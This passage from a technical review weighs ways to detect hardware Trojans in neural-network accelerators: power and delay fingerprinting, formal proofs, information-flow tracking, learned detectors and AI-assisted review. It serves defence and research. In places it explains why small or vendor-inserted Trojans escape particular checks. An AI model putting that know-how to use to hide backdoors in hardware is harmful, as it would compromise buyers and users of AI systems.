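If the comparison finds a discrepancy, the cause is still unknown. Warnecke and colleagues say that the backdoor and its input pattern would remain unidentified and that suitable methods for identifying them are lacking. The discrepancy could also come from a design bug, a defective chip or a mistake in the software copy. Running the same input on a second chip would help identify a manufacturing defect, which is unlikely to affect both chips in the same way. But it would not distinguish a Trojan from a design bug, since either would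 be in every chip made from the design.

Warnecke and colleagues did not measure a detection rate for this method, and Lee and colleagues' survey does not report one. Published accuracy figures give a rough idea of what a comparison could find. Even the mildest *FINN-Tro* Trojan, which an accuracy test could easily miss, must have changed at least nine answers in every 1,000. The *FINN-Tro* accelerators use simple integer arithmetic, so an exact software copy should match a clean accelerator on every answer.

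## Does side-channel analysis transfer?

In principle, side-channel analysis works on an accelerator as it does on any other chip if the buyer suspects only the foundry, but the best-known methods fail if the buyer suspects the vendor. Direct evidence is scarce in both cases because most published tests used cipher circuits.

The main advantage of side-channel analysis over logic testing is that the Trojan doesn't have to activate. Even a dormant Trojan has gates that leak a little current, a trigger that may switch as its inputs change, and wires that slightly slow the signals they connect to. A tester who measures power, signal delay or electromagnetic emission may notice these effects while every output is still correct. But the tester has to know what a clean chip's measurements would be.

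### IC fingerprinting

Dakshi Agrawal and four colleagues introduced the best-known method, IC fingerprinting, in 2007. It has four steps:

1. Run the same inputs on a sample of chips and record each chip's power trace, which is its power draw over time.
2. Take those chips apart to confirm that they match the design.
3. Work out from their traces how much clean chips normally differ. This normal range is the fingerprint.
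4. Run the same inputs on the remaining chips, and reject any whose trace falls outside the range.

Agrawal's group simulated RSA encryption circuits with Trojans between 0.01% and 1.4% of the main circuit's size. Jin and Makris (2008) report in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* that simple power comparisons failed because the Trojans drew too little of the total power. Agrawal's group then turned to a statistical technique, the Karhunen–Loève expansion, which uses patterns in how clean chips differ from one another.

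Suppose chips vary by about 5% in their power draw at two moments, A and B. A chip that draws more at A also draws more at B, so the gap between the two readings varies by only 0.2%. A Trojan that adds 1% at B is hard to see in the B reading alone, because it shifts that reading by only a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), but it shifts the gap by five standard deviations. *Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a University of New Mexico lecture, describes this technique of comparing readings as a projection of the data that can separate Trojan chips from clean ones. Jin and Makris considered it useful for relatively large Trojans and low process variation, but doubted that it would find small Trojans in complex chips.

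### Path-delay fingerprinting

A path delay is the time a signal takes to pass through a series of gates. Jin and Makris proposed fingerprinting these delays because total power is too coarse a measure for a large circuit. A Trojan that is tiny compared with the whole chip may still noticeably slow one path.

They simulated 990 clean copies of a DES encryption circuit, about as large as 3,147 simple logic gates, and 200 copies with each of four Trojans. They applied 163 test patterns to each chip and timed its 64 outputs, which gave 10,432 delays per chip. For each output, they compressed the 163 delays into three numbers, plotted every clean chip as a point in three dimensions, and found the smallest convex shape that contained all the points. They treated a chip as suspect if, for any output, its point fell far outside that output's shape.

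Size was a poor guide to how easy these Trojans were to find. Three of them took up only 0.13% of the circuit each, and the method caught all 600 chips that contained them. The fourth was about six times as large, at 0.76%, but the method caught only 36% of the chips that contained it. The smaller Trojans added a gate to an existing path, whereas the larger one only drew on a signal and so slowed that signal much less.

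The perfect score on the small Trojans is probably too optimistic. Jin and Makris used all 990 clean chips to build the shapes and reported no test on other clean chips, so the study gives no false-alarm rate. With 64 shapes, that rate could be high. If each shape wrongly excluded 1% of clean chips, independently of the others, 47% of clean chips would fall outside at least one shape.

The simulation also varied the properties of each type of gate by up to 7.5% from chip to chip, so all gates of one type on a chip became faster or slower together. On a real chip, identical gates also differ from one another. *Quantification of Power Based Hardware Trojan Detection* similarly criticizes most power-based studies for either lacking a realistic model of variation between and within chips or using large Trojans.

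Researchers have since designed circuits that measure delays inside the chip. Ismari, Plusquellic and colleagues (2016), in *On Detecting Delay Anomalies Introduced by Hardware Trojans*, describe one with a resolution of about 25 picoseconds, or 1.25% of a clock cycle at 500 MHz. *Trojan detection based on delay variations* presents another, REBEL, in a floating-point unit, which is much more like an accelerator than a cipher is. The researchers inserted adjustable circuits that imitate the load a Trojan's wiring would add. A company that writes its own RTL could include a delay-measuring circuit to check its foundry's work, but a buyer can't add one to a finished chip.

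Delay measurements may be particularly useful against the wear-out Trojan that Heidary and Joardar simulated. On a path that should take 1,500 picoseconds, the 16% to 29% slowdown after one year would add 240 to 435 picoseconds, about 10 to 17 times the resolution of the circuit Ismari and colleagues describe. A buyer who had measured the chip on delivery could compare later measurements with the original ones, which would largely cancel out process variation. The buyer would still need a reliable estimate of normal aging.

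### Measurement noise and process variation

A power reading from one chip is roughly the sum of four terms:

*m* = *μ* + *c* + *e* + *t*

Here *μ* is the average for clean chips of this design, *c* is this chip's deviation due to process variation, *e* is the measurement noise in this reading, and *t* is the contribution of a Trojan, if there is one.

The noise changes from reading to reading, so averaging *N* readings reduces its standard deviation by a factor of √*N*. If the noise is 2% of the chip's power, averaging 10,000 readings reduces it to 0.02%. But averaging doesn't reduce *c* or *t*, because they are the same in every reading. The tester gets a precise value for *c* + *t* but can't tell how much of it comes from a Trojan.

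Suppose a Trojan adds 0.1% to a chip's power, and power varies across clean chips with a standard deviation of 5%. The Trojan shifts the reading by only 0.02 standard deviations. A threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of clean chips would then reject about 5.2% of infected ones, which is hardly better than rejecting chips at random.

Measuring more chips would help, but the tester would need about 39,000 clean chips and 39,000 infected ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1% difference between the two groups, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Even then, a slight change in the factory's process between the two batches could produce the same difference.

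### Does a small overhead make a Trojan undetectable?

Developers of accelerator Trojans often use this kind of arithmetic to argue that side-channel analysis would fail. *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, a Help Net Security news article about HAMLOCK, concludes that a tester who compared an infected chip with a clean one "would see noise".

That may be true of a single total for each chip, but it depends on how much clean chips vary. HAMLOCK's largest reported power increase is 3.39%. If clean chips have a standard deviation of 5%, that increase is about 0.7 standard deviations, and a tester with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 17% of infected chips. If the standard deviation is 1%, the increase is about 3.4 standard deviations, and the same tester would catch about 96%.

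A total power measurement also averages over the whole chip and the whole measurement period. Suppose a Trojan adds 0.1% to the chip's average power but draws all of it during 1% of the clock cycles. It adds 10% to the average power during those cycles. If a tester could separately measure 100 regions that draw equal power, the same Trojan, if confined to one region, would add 10% to that region's average power.

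In practice the gain is smaller than these figures suggest. Random differences between transistors cancel out less within a small region than over a whole chip, so clean regions vary more than clean chips do. The chip's power wiring also spreads local disturbances to neighboring regions and smooths out brief ones. A payload that doesn't switch while dormant produces only a small, steady leakage current, so there are no bursts of activity to look for.

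Local measurements also require more access. *PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026) summarizes earlier methods that measure an idle chip's current at several supply pads at once, or read an array of voltage sensors built into the chip. These methods can in principle find dormant Trojans, but the supply-pad method needs calibration data from a population of chips, and the sensors have to be part of the chip's design.

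*MacLeR* (2020) offers some evidence that finer measurements help. It detects Trojans in microprocessors using correlations between the power draws of the instructions they execute. In these detailed profiles, Trojans caused significantly larger changes than process variation and aging did. On average, process variation reduced detection accuracy by less than 1%, and process variation combined with worst-case aging reduced it by less than 9%.

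*MacLeR*'s instruction profiles don't apply directly to an accelerator that runs a fixed schedule, but a tester who knows when each layer runs could compare measurements from the same part of the schedule across thousands of inferences. On a programmable accelerator, the tester could also set the weights to zero, so that the multipliers switch very little and a Trojan elsewhere accounts for a larger share of the remaining power. Both methods would still need a baseline.

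### When every chip contains the Trojan

Comparing chips with each other can't reveal a Trojan that the vendor put in the design. Suppose a clean accelerator would draw 100 milliwatts and the Trojan adds one. Every chip then draws about 101, and the tester takes that as normal.

A bigger Trojan would be no easier to find this way. If it added 20 milliwatts, all the chips would draw about 120 milliwatts, and their readings would still match. The buyer might complain that the accelerator was inefficient, but would have no measurement that pointed to a Trojan. The debate over whether process variation hides a 0.1% overhead is therefore largely irrelevant to a dishonest vendor's accelerator.

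FPGAs can reduce the problem because a buyer can load two bitstreams onto the same FPGA in turn and measure both on the same transistors. A company that trusts its RTL but not the integrator could build its own bitstream and compare it with the one it received. However, two builds of the same RTL may arrange the logic differently, and this alone can change the power draw, as it probably did in *FINN-Tro*. A buyer who gets the whole core from an untrusted vendor has no clean RTL to build from.

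### Methods that need no golden chip

In *Hardware Trojan Power & EM Side-Channel dataset*, Yasaei, Faezi and Al Faruque identify the need for a trusted identical chip as one of two major limitations of earlier work. Methods described as "golden-free" don't require that chip, but they still need some other reference.

| What replaces the golden chip | What the method assumes | Could it find a vendor's Trojan? |
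|---|---|---|
| Delays or power predicted from the design | The design files are clean | No |
| Matching parts of the same chip | The Trojan doesn't affect all of them equally | Only if it is in some of the parts |
| The same chip at another time | The Trojan's activity changes over time | Sometimes |
| A general model of clean behavior | Clean accelerators resemble the model | Possibly |

*LASCA* is an example of the first type. It measures delays with a clock-frequency sweep, in which the tester repeats a test at increasing clock speeds until a signal arrives too late. An earlier method compared the results with those from a golden chip. *LASCA* replaces that chip with machine learning that accounts for properties such as gate type, gate size and wiring load. Its threat model is a dishonest foundry that receives the finished layout, so the tester still needs a clean design.

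Comparing parts of the same chip might suit accelerators unusually well. Process variation tends to affect nearby parts in similar ways, and an accelerator may have hundreds of identical processing elements. A tester could give them all the same weights and activations and look for one that is slower or draws more power. This could expose a foundry's change to a single element. The test would miss a Trojan that the vendor added to the element's RTL, because every copy would have it. It would also miss a Trojan in the memory controller, because there may be no second controller to compare it with.

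Comparing a chip with itself over time could help find Trojans that count inferences. If the tester resets an accelerator's ordinary registers before each run and submits the same image every time, most of the circuitry should go through the same steps. A counter that the reset doesn't clear would be in a different state on each run, and might leave a small but regular difference in the power trace. The tester would have to allow for temperature changes and legitimate counters, such as those that record how many jobs the chip has done. This method would miss a Trojan whose dormant circuitry behaves identically on every run.

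Other researchers look for Trojans in a chip's electromagnetic emission. *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) and *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026) both concern always-on Trojans. Few published accelerator Trojans are always on, though the wear-out Trojan and the Wi-Fi leak that Barbaza and colleagues built are. An accelerator's emission also depends on the network it runs, so a reference-free method would have to distinguish unusual circuitry from an unusual network.

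### Power-trace studies from 2026

Two power-trace studies from July 2026 report promising results, but neither tested an accelerator. Both used the dataset that Yasaei and colleagues published, which contains traces from circuits on an FPGA board.

In *PATCH-FFT*, Senevirathne and Rezaei tried to detect eight key-leaking Trojans in an AES encryption circuit. Their method splits each power trace into its component frequencies, because circuitry that switches at regular intervals adds power at particular frequencies. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then classifies the result.

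On average, it classified 89.56% of traces correctly in the dormant-Trojan test and 92.31% in the active-Trojan test. As in the path-delay study, accuracy depended heavily on the kind of Trojan. In the dormant test, accuracy ranged from 77.3% for a Trojan that leaks the key through tiny changes in leakage current to 100% for one with circuitry that switches continually.

These percentages are for single traces. A tester can record thousands of traces from one chip and take a majority vote, which can correct independent errors but not those caused by process variation. If all errors were independent, a vote over 101 traces would make even the 77.3% detector almost certain to be right. But if process variation makes a clean chip resemble an infected one, it will do so in every trace, and the vote will also be wrong.

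The study can't show how common such chips are, because the traces for each Trojan came from a single FPGA. Senevirathne and Rezaei simulated process variation by altering the test traces, and accuracy on dormant Trojans fell to 88.71% at 5% variation and 80.42% at 20%. Most of that loss came from random noise added to the traces, whereas real process variation would shift all of one chip's traces in much the same way.

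The training requirements are another obstacle for a buyer. The researchers trained a separate model for each Trojan, using labeled traces from clean and infected circuits, and tested it on other traces of the same kind. They left detection of unfamiliar Trojans to future work. To use the method on an accelerator, a buyer would apparently need to train it on both an infected version and a clean one, which is the golden reference the buyer lacks.

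There is also some doubt about what the detector learned to distinguish. *PATCH-FFT* uses "Trojan-disabled" for a dormant Trojan when describing the data, but its "TrojanDisabled" class means no Trojan. Yasaei and colleagues describe recordings made with a Trojan present, either inactive or active. If the supposedly clean traces came from circuits with an inactive Trojan, the accuracy figures would not measure how well the method tells clean circuits from infected ones.

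The second study, *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei, 2026), covered an AES circuit and a serial port. The Trojans took up 0.29% to 4.46% of the host circuit's area. Even the smallest was larger, relative to its host, than the Trojans in HAMLOCK or the one Warnecke and colleagues built.

The main model here trains only on Trojan-free traces, learning to predict each power sample from the previous 50. A large average error suggests a Trojan, but the researchers still needed labeled traces from infected circuits to set the error threshold. They write that the original dataset addressed process variation by using two boards, but *PATCH-FFT* describes one FPGA for each Trojan and no natural variation between chips. Even two boards would be far too few to estimate how much chips vary across a production run.

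Senevirathne and colleagues conclude that Trojans causing variations below 3% of peak power can evade their method. They found this limit by adding random noise to clean traces instead of testing Trojans of different sizes. A real Trojan may draw power in a pattern that repeats from one trace to the next. Averaging the traces would preserve that pattern while removing noise, so the 3% figure shouldn't be read as a general limit on what power measurements can detect.

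An older paper, *An AI-Enabled Side Channel Power Analysis Based Hardware Trojan Detection Method* (Puspa, Enan and colleagues, 2024), also used an AES circuit, with twelve Trojans. Good results on AES show that a classifier can separate certain circuits by their power draw, but they don't provide an error rate for an accelerator, which has different circuitry and whose power draw depends on its weights as well as its inputs.

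### Evidence from accelerators

At least one study addresses this question directly: *ML-Based Hardware Trojan Detection in AI Accelerators via Power Side-Channel Analysis* (Baltagi, Nasser and Baghdadi, 2026), cited in *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* (Bhunia, Kule and Rahaman, 2026). For a buyer, the source of such a detector's clean traces matters more than its overall accuracy. If they came from a Trojan-free build of the same accelerator, the detector could help a company that trusts its own RTL but would be hard to use on a vendor's closed design.

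If the training and test sets include traces from the same chip, the test doesn't show whether the detector works despite process variation. If both sets use the same network, it doesn't show whether the detector still works when the buyer loads new weights. The detector also needs a low false-alarm rate when Trojans are rare. If one accelerator in 1,000 has a Trojan, and a detector flags 95% of infected chips and 5% of clean ones, only about 2% of the flagged chips would be infected.

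Power measurements on accelerators can detect other kinds of attack. *A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2023) describes UniGuard, which places a time-to-digital converter on the same FPGA as the accelerator. The converter senses small voltage changes through their effect on signal delay, and a trained classifier looks for anomalies in the readings during inference. The researchers report high accuracy against several attacks on AI models, but they did not test UniGuard on hardware Trojans.

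UniGuard shows that a power sensor can detect differences in what an accelerator computes. But an attack on the model can change activations across many layers, while a dormant Trojan may affect only a few gates. The same sensitivity could cause false alarms, since new weights or an unusual batch of images changes the power draw of a clean accelerator. A tester would therefore have to record the baseline with the same network and inputs as the test, and record it again whenever the network changed.

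## Can reviewing the design files find a Trojan?

If the buyer can read the design files, reviewing them can reveal a Trojan that a dishonest vendor put there. The Trojan's logic is in the files even if its trigger never occurs, so a reviewer doesn't have to activate it or measure its power draw. One research group has found Trojans this way in a small neural-network circuit, but most of the evidence comes from encryption cores and serial ports.

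### What the buyer receives

*Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues, 2018) lists three forms in which vendors deliver cores: soft cores as RTL, firm cores as netlists, and hard cores as finished layouts. Some buyers get less design information than any of these forms provides.

| What the buyer receives | What the buyer can do with it |
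|---|---|
| Readable RTL | Read the code, prove properties of it, run automated detectors |
| Netlist | Prove properties and run detectors, but with little of the original code's structure to guide a human reader |
| Layout | The same as for a netlist, once an engineer has extracted one |
| Encrypted RTL | Simulate the core with design tools that hold the key, without seeing the logic |
| Finished device only | Nothing, unless someone first recovers the design from the silicon or bitstream |

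RTL is much easier to read than a netlist. *TrojanLoC* points out that a single RTL statement can expand into thousands of gates, and synthesis tools merge and rearrange logic, so a Trojan's gates are mixed with those of the legitimate design.

Buyers may get only encrypted design files. For example, anyone can download the RTL of the commercial core that Warnecke and colleagues attacked, but the vendor has encrypted it under an industry standard, IEEE 1735. The encryption keeps honest buyers from reading the code, but it doesn't guarantee that the code is unaltered, because researchers have found weaknesses in the standard.

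### Logic that rarely affects an output

A Trojan's trigger circuitry almost never changes what the chip does. Three well-known methods look for such logic without needing a golden reference.

Unused-circuit identification (UCI) flags any part of a circuit that has no effect on the outputs during the tests engineers already run on the design. If those tests exercise too little of the design, UCI also flags a lot of legitimate logic.

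FANCI, short for "functional analysis for nearly-unused circuit identification", needs no tests. It estimates how much each signal influences the logic it feeds and flags signals whose influence falls below a threshold. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 only when eight input bits match a fixed pattern. Flipping one bit changes the output only if the other seven match, which happens in one of their 128 combinations. In an exclusive-or gate, flipping either input always changes the output. A complete truth table for a circuit with 64 inputs would have 2⁶⁴ rows, so FANCI uses an approximate one.

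Like UCI, VeriTrust uses test results, but it focuses on conditions that the tests never covered. It looks there for signals that do not affect the circuit's normal function and might be inputs to a trigger.

The survey *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018) compares the errors of FANCI and VeriTrust. FANCI raises many false alarms if its threshold is high and may miss Trojans if it is low. VeriTrust raises some false alarms even after thorough testing, and the survey lists its rate of missed Trojans as unknown. Either method would probably raise some false alarms on an accelerator, because legitimate logic, such as the logic that caps a running sum when it overflows, may have no effect for millions of inferences.

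Nahiyan and colleagues report that other researchers have designed Trojans that evade all three methods. FANCI's developers partly addressed this problem by assessing FANCI in an adversarial exercise, arguing that benchmarks and attacks already known to academics are not always equivalent to a live opponent (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, *A red team/blue team assessment of functional analysis methods*, 2014). A check that a well-informed attacker can evade may still catch a careless one, and it takes few resources to run. A flagged signal is therefore worth investigating, but a clean result is weak evidence that the design has no Trojan.

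### Proving a property

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of test inputs. An engineer writes a property, a statement that should always be true of the circuit. A program called a model checker then searches for a sequence of inputs that would make the property false. It returns either such a sequence, called a counterexample, or a proof that none exists.

For a processing element, one property might be that each new running sum equals the old sum plus the weight times the activation. Testing every combination of an 8-bit weight, an 8-bit activation and a 32-bit sum would take days, but a proof covers them all without trying each one. However, this property constrains only the running sum, so a processing element that computed every sum correctly and also sent its weights to a spare output would satisfy it.

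Many proofs also cover only a limited time. Bounded model checking examines a set number of clock cycles after the starting point. At 200 MHz, a proof of 1,000 cycles covers five microseconds of operation, so it can't rule out a Trojan that activates after a week.

A poorly worded property can cause false alarms too. Nahiyan and colleagues tested a published property for leaks on a tiny benchmark circuit. The property said that an output must never equal a secret input or its opposite. The model checker reported a leak from an input to an output that isn't connected to it, because it had found values for the other inputs that made the two bits match. The engineer wanted to know whether information could travel from the input to the output, but the property only tested whether their values were related.

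### Following secrets through the circuit

Information-flow tracking labels the secret data in a design and works out where the label can go. In the gate-level version, every bit in the circuit has an extra bit that records whether secret data could have influenced it. If a secret bit and a public 0 enter an AND gate, the output is 0 whatever the secret is, so the label stops there. If the public bit is 1, the output equals the secret bit, so the label passes through.

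The engineer then states where the label may go. For an encryption core, engineers usually allow the key's label to reach only the encrypted output. This exception is necessary because the encrypted message depends on the key. But Nahiyan and colleagues point out that tracking can't distinguish proper use of a permitted output from a leak through it.

This problem is worse in accelerators. Every logit depends on both the weights and the user's input, so both labels reach the normal output even in a clean design. Tracking could still expose a leak by radio or through an unused pin, but a rule that permits weights to influence the answers doesn't limit how much the answers reveal about them.

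Scan chains cause further trouble, because in test mode a label on one register can spread to every register after it.

Nahiyan and colleagues proposed a different way to trace a secret: treat the wire carrying it as if it had a manufacturing fault, and use ordinary test-generation software to find every point where the fault could have an effect. They report accurately identifying Trojans in 18 Trust-Hub benchmarks. Their method assumes the buyer knows only what the core is supposed to do, not how it works inside.

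### Proofs on a neural-network circuit

*Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence for accelerators. It tried formal verification on a circuit that recognizes handwritten digits. The network has two convolution layers, which apply the same small set of weights at each position in an image, followed by two ordinary layers. Without a Trojan, the circuit was 99.64% accurate.

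The researchers made five infected versions. Four fed wrong data into the convolutions, which reduced accuracy to between 6.32% and 96.96% once the Trojan was active. The fifth leaked weights and left accuracy at 99.64%. On average, the Trojans added 0.4% to the circuit's area and 0.33% to its power, with no extra delay. Seven days of simulation with randomly chosen images didn't activate any of them.

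Chen and colleagues then wrote properties for JasperGold, a commercial model checker from Cadence. One group of properties required that all data used in a convolution come from the accelerator's memory. Another required that weights never reach the circuit's outputs without passing through the convolution arithmetic. The model checker found all five Trojans, in 0.3 seconds on average, and displayed the illegal path for each.

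The gap between seven days and 0.3 seconds is impressive, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to simulation because the same people designed both the Trojans and the properties. Each property describes the kind of path that the Trojans created, and the designers knew which internal signals carried the weights. The study doesn't show how well an outside reviewer would find Trojans in an unfamiliar core.

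Even so, a reviewer who had never seen these Trojans could plausibly have thought of both rules, because they describe how data should move through any accelerator of this type. The rules check the route that data takes, not whether the values are correct, so a reviewer would need other rules as well. Chen and colleagues also wrote properties for the calculations in each module, but writing these requires a detailed specification.

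A later study by some of the same researchers, *Empirical study on security verification and assessment of neural network accelerator* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023), covered six Trojans with less than 1.5% overhead. Most either succeeded more than 98% of the time or leaked data without causing functional errors. The researchers again recommend formal verification, and propose a risk assessment to help engineers decide which checks to do first.

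### Comparing a design with itself

Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*, developed a proof that needs neither a golden reference nor a specification. It works on "non-interfering" accelerators, in which the result for one input doesn't depend on any earlier or later input. A sequential trigger has to remember something about the past, and a clean accelerator of this kind should have nothing relevant to remember. The method has five steps:

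1. Make two identical copies of the design, including any Trojan it contains.
2. Let the model checker choose any starting state for each copy. In one, a Trojan might be about to act, while in the other it is still dormant.
3. Give both copies the same inputs from then on.
4. Try to prove that their registers and outputs will match. A mismatch means that something from the past is affecting the circuit.
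5. List any registers and outputs that the inputs never influence, and inspect them separately, since they could belong to a Trojan that runs on its own timer.

The model checker can start from any state, so it doesn't have to work through the events leading up to the trigger. This avoids the main weakness of bounded proofs, because a Trojan that triggers after a year is no harder to find than one that triggers after a second.

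The method found all 28 sequential Trojans the researchers tested, 25 in AES cores and three in RSA cores. Each proof took one to three seconds. The method raised no false alarms on the clean AES cores and two on the RSA cores, which the researchers examined and dismissed. They also found a Trojan in a serial port, after resolving three false alarms. Dismissing an alarm relies on an engineer's judgment that the remembered value is harmless.

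None of these circuits was a neural-network accelerator, although the method might suit some accelerators. Warnecke and colleagues describe machine-learning accelerators as usually stateless, meaning that they keep no record of the context in which they operate. An image classifier should give the same answer to the same picture whatever came before it. But an accelerator that stores weights will give different answers with different weights, so the engineer would have to require both copies to start with the same weights. The output of a language-model accelerator with a cache is meant to depend on earlier text, so the accelerator doesn't fit the definition without further adjustments.

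Independence from past inputs seems to be the only structural feature of accelerators that a study has shown to help reviewers find Trojans, and so far only in encryption cores. Checking for this independence would be worth trying on the counting Trojan in *FINN-Tro*, which the compiler's standard checks missed. The method doesn't cover combinational triggers, so Duque Antón and colleagues left out three benchmarks. It isn't designed for always-on Trojans either, since both copies of the design would behave the same way.

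### Who carries out the proof?

Warnecke and colleagues argue that formal verification is ineffective against a dishonest designer or supplier because that same party would have to perform the verification. They add that information-flow methods require the engineer to know enough about the core's internals to choose which points to observe.

The objection about formal verification is largely correct for an encrypted core or a finished device, because the buyer can't run a proof on logic they can't read. A vendor's report that the core passed is only as trustworthy as the vendor. The vendor could instead supply a proof that the buyer's software can check, an approach called proof-carrying hardware. Warnecke and colleagues consider this approach open to similar objections and note that it scales poorly. The buyer would still have to confirm that the proof applies to the delivered circuit.

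The objection is much weaker when the buyer has readable RTL, because the buyer can then run the model checker. The main difficulty becomes understanding the design's internals, and how much a reviewer must understand depends on the method. Chen and colleagues had to know where the weights were stored and which signals carried them. Duque Antón and colleagues could start without a specification, but they needed some understanding of the design to recognize false alarms. A buyer without that expertise could pay an independent laboratory to do the work, if the vendor agreed to share the code.

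Warnecke and colleagues recommend open designs as one way to allow independent verification, but they caution that someone could still replace the verified design during manufacturing.

### Detectors that learn from examples

Other researchers use labeled examples to train software to recognize Trojans. Many of these detectors represent the circuit as a graph, with a node for each gate and an edge for each wire. A graph neural network starts with a short description of each gate, such as its type and number of connections, and repeatedly updates it using the descriptions of neighboring gates. After three rounds, each description reflects gates up to three connections away. A classifier then uses the description to label the gate as normal or suspicious.

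Bhunia and colleagues report that their 2026 detector found 99.59% of Trojan gates and cleared 99.98% of normal ones. All the test circuits came from Trust-Hub, and the largest had fewer than 10,000 gates. By comparison, the commercial accelerator core studied by Warnecke and colleagues uses about 37,000 lookup tables and 90,000 flip-flops.

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.02% would flag about 200 gates in a clean design with a million gates. If the same design contained a 50-gate Trojan, the detector would flag about 250, of which one in five would be malicious. An engineer could inspect that many, but virtually every large design would have some flagged gates, so the flags alone wouldn't show whether a design contained a Trojan.

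The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because the study's results are inconsistent. Its table lists only two false alarms among roughly 75,000 normal gates, or about 27 per million, but the average of its rates for individual circuits is about 5,900 per million. Most of that average comes from one circuit with 17 normal gates, for which the table lists no false alarms but shows only 88.23% of normal gates correctly cleared.

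A recent contest offers a better test, because the organizers withheld the final circuits from the competitors (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, 2026). The organizers gave out 30 labeled netlists and evaluated the entries on 60 others, 40 with Trojans and 20 without. The top five teams correctly classified only 70% of the clean netlists. At that rate, a buyer with 20 clean cores would have to investigate about six of them unnecessarily.

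Nader Tehrani and colleagues did better with hand-written rules for the ten types of Trojan in the contest. Their rules correctly classified 19 of the 20 clean netlists and processed all 60 in under a minute. They also trained a small language model on the same task of locating the Trojan's gates, but on average only about 20% of the gates it flagged were part of a Trojan. The rules should recognize variations on the ten types, but there is no reason to expect them to find a type they weren't written for.

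Eight of the ten types came from Trust-Hub and two from industrial circuits that do arithmetic. Those two are probably the closest to an accelerator. The rule for them flags any output bit that depends on more than four different input numbers, which Nader Tehrani and colleagues say is rare in ordinary logic. But an accelerator that adds up several products at once has such bits by design, so the rule might flag legitimate arithmetic.

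### Do the training examples resemble accelerator Trojans?

Reviewing the design files usually doesn't find a Trojan. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2024) notes that the accuracy of machine-learning detectors depends on their training data, which is most often the Trust-Hub benchmarks. Those benchmarks include no neural-network accelerators.

*TrojanLoC* avoids Trust-Hub by using a much larger set of artificial examples. Its developers had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, add Trojans to about 4,000 clean designs, which produced more than 17,000 infected versions. They removed comments and variable names that would reveal the Trojans. A second language model, already trained on RTL code, converted each design into a list of numbers for a classifier, which achieved an F1 score of 0.99. F1 combines the share of Trojans found with the share of alarms that were correct, and 1 is perfect.

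Two older graph-based detectors did much worse on the same designs. GNN4TJ was 27% accurate and couldn't process 14% of the designs. TrojanSAINT was 80% accurate, but 21% of the designs failed the synthesis step it requires. Since about 80% of the examples had Trojans, a detector that flagged every design would also have been about 80% accurate.

These results show how badly a detector can do on Trojans unlike those it was built for. *TrojanLoC* could have the same problem. One language model wrote all its Trojans, so the classifier may have learned to recognize patterns in that model's code. The test would also have been easier if versions of the same original design appeared in both the training and test sets. Each design was a single module, whereas an accelerator has many, and a Trojan may be spread across more than one.

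*TrojanLoC* ranks each line of code by how suspicious it is, which may be the most useful result for a human reviewer. The Trojan's lines consistently ranked in the top 3% to 5%, so a reviewer would have 300 to 500 lines to read closely in a 10,000-line core. No one has shown that the ranking works as well on accelerators, but if it did, it would make manual review far more practical.

If a Trojan is split between the neural network's weights and the circuit, a reviewer who has only the RTL may find odd logic but not be able to tell what would trigger it.

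### AI assistants

Language models can also take part in a review more directly, by explaining code, writing tests and running verification tools. *TrojanLoC* simply asked GPT-4o whether each design had a Trojan. GPT-4o was right 94% of the time, but it was less reliable on clean designs than on infected ones.

VeriChat is a more elaborate assistant that searches a library of about 28,000 research papers and other documents and can run open-source design tools. Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *VeriChat*, demonstrated it on a core that performs one step of AES encryption and contains a key-leaking Trojan. Random inputs would activate the Trojan only about once in 17 million cycles. The assistant worked in four stages:

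1. It checked the code for syntax errors and found none.
2. It ran a synthesis tool and noticed seven flip-flops that the encryption step shouldn't need.
3. It wrote a simulation that activated the Trojan, and observed the key leaking.
4. It wrote a property stating that the key must not leak, and a model checker found a counterexample.

This sequence is realistic for a human reviewer too, but the example was easy because the core was small and some of its signals had names such as "trojan_armed". The assistant wrote the property that exposed the leak on its third attempt, after two that included other checks that also failed. A badly written property could produce a false alarm on a clean core, but the demonstration didn't include one. The study's headline score of 87.73% is the share of factual claims that were correct in the assistant's answers to 40 questions, not a detection rate.

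*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, April 2026) examined a real accelerator, NVDLA, whose RTL NVIDIA has published. The study applied an automated workflow to NVDLA, focusing on the module that receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the chip. Language models identified what needed protection, described a possible threat and wrote the tests.

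In simulation, the module forwarded 30 of 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission. It also accepted the remaining request, but that one went to an unused address that the test setup didn't monitor. The researchers describe this as a weakness of the module in isolation. The missing check may be harmless if another part of the system blocks unauthorized requests before they reach the module.

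The case study shows that an AI workflow can analyze part of a real accelerator and produce a finding that an engineer can verify by simulation. It does not show whether the workflow can detect Trojans, because the researchers neither planted a Trojan nor looked for one. The workflow also needed the RTL, which NVIDIA provides for this accelerator but many vendors do not provide for theirs.

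## Can the delivered device be checked against its design?

An electron microscope can show whether a foundry followed the layout it received, but this is useful only to a buyer who has that layout and trusts it. Reviewing the design files can reveal tampering at the design house, but not changes made after the files leave it. An accelerator on an FPGA needs a third kind of check, because its circuit is in the bitstream and not in the silicon.

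### Comparing a chip with its layout

Designers assemble most digital logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as a NAND gate or a flip-flop. A foundry's library typically has a few hundred types of cell. Filler cells, which have no logic function, occupy the gaps. A layout file records the type and position of every cell, so a tester can check the chip against the file one cell at a time.

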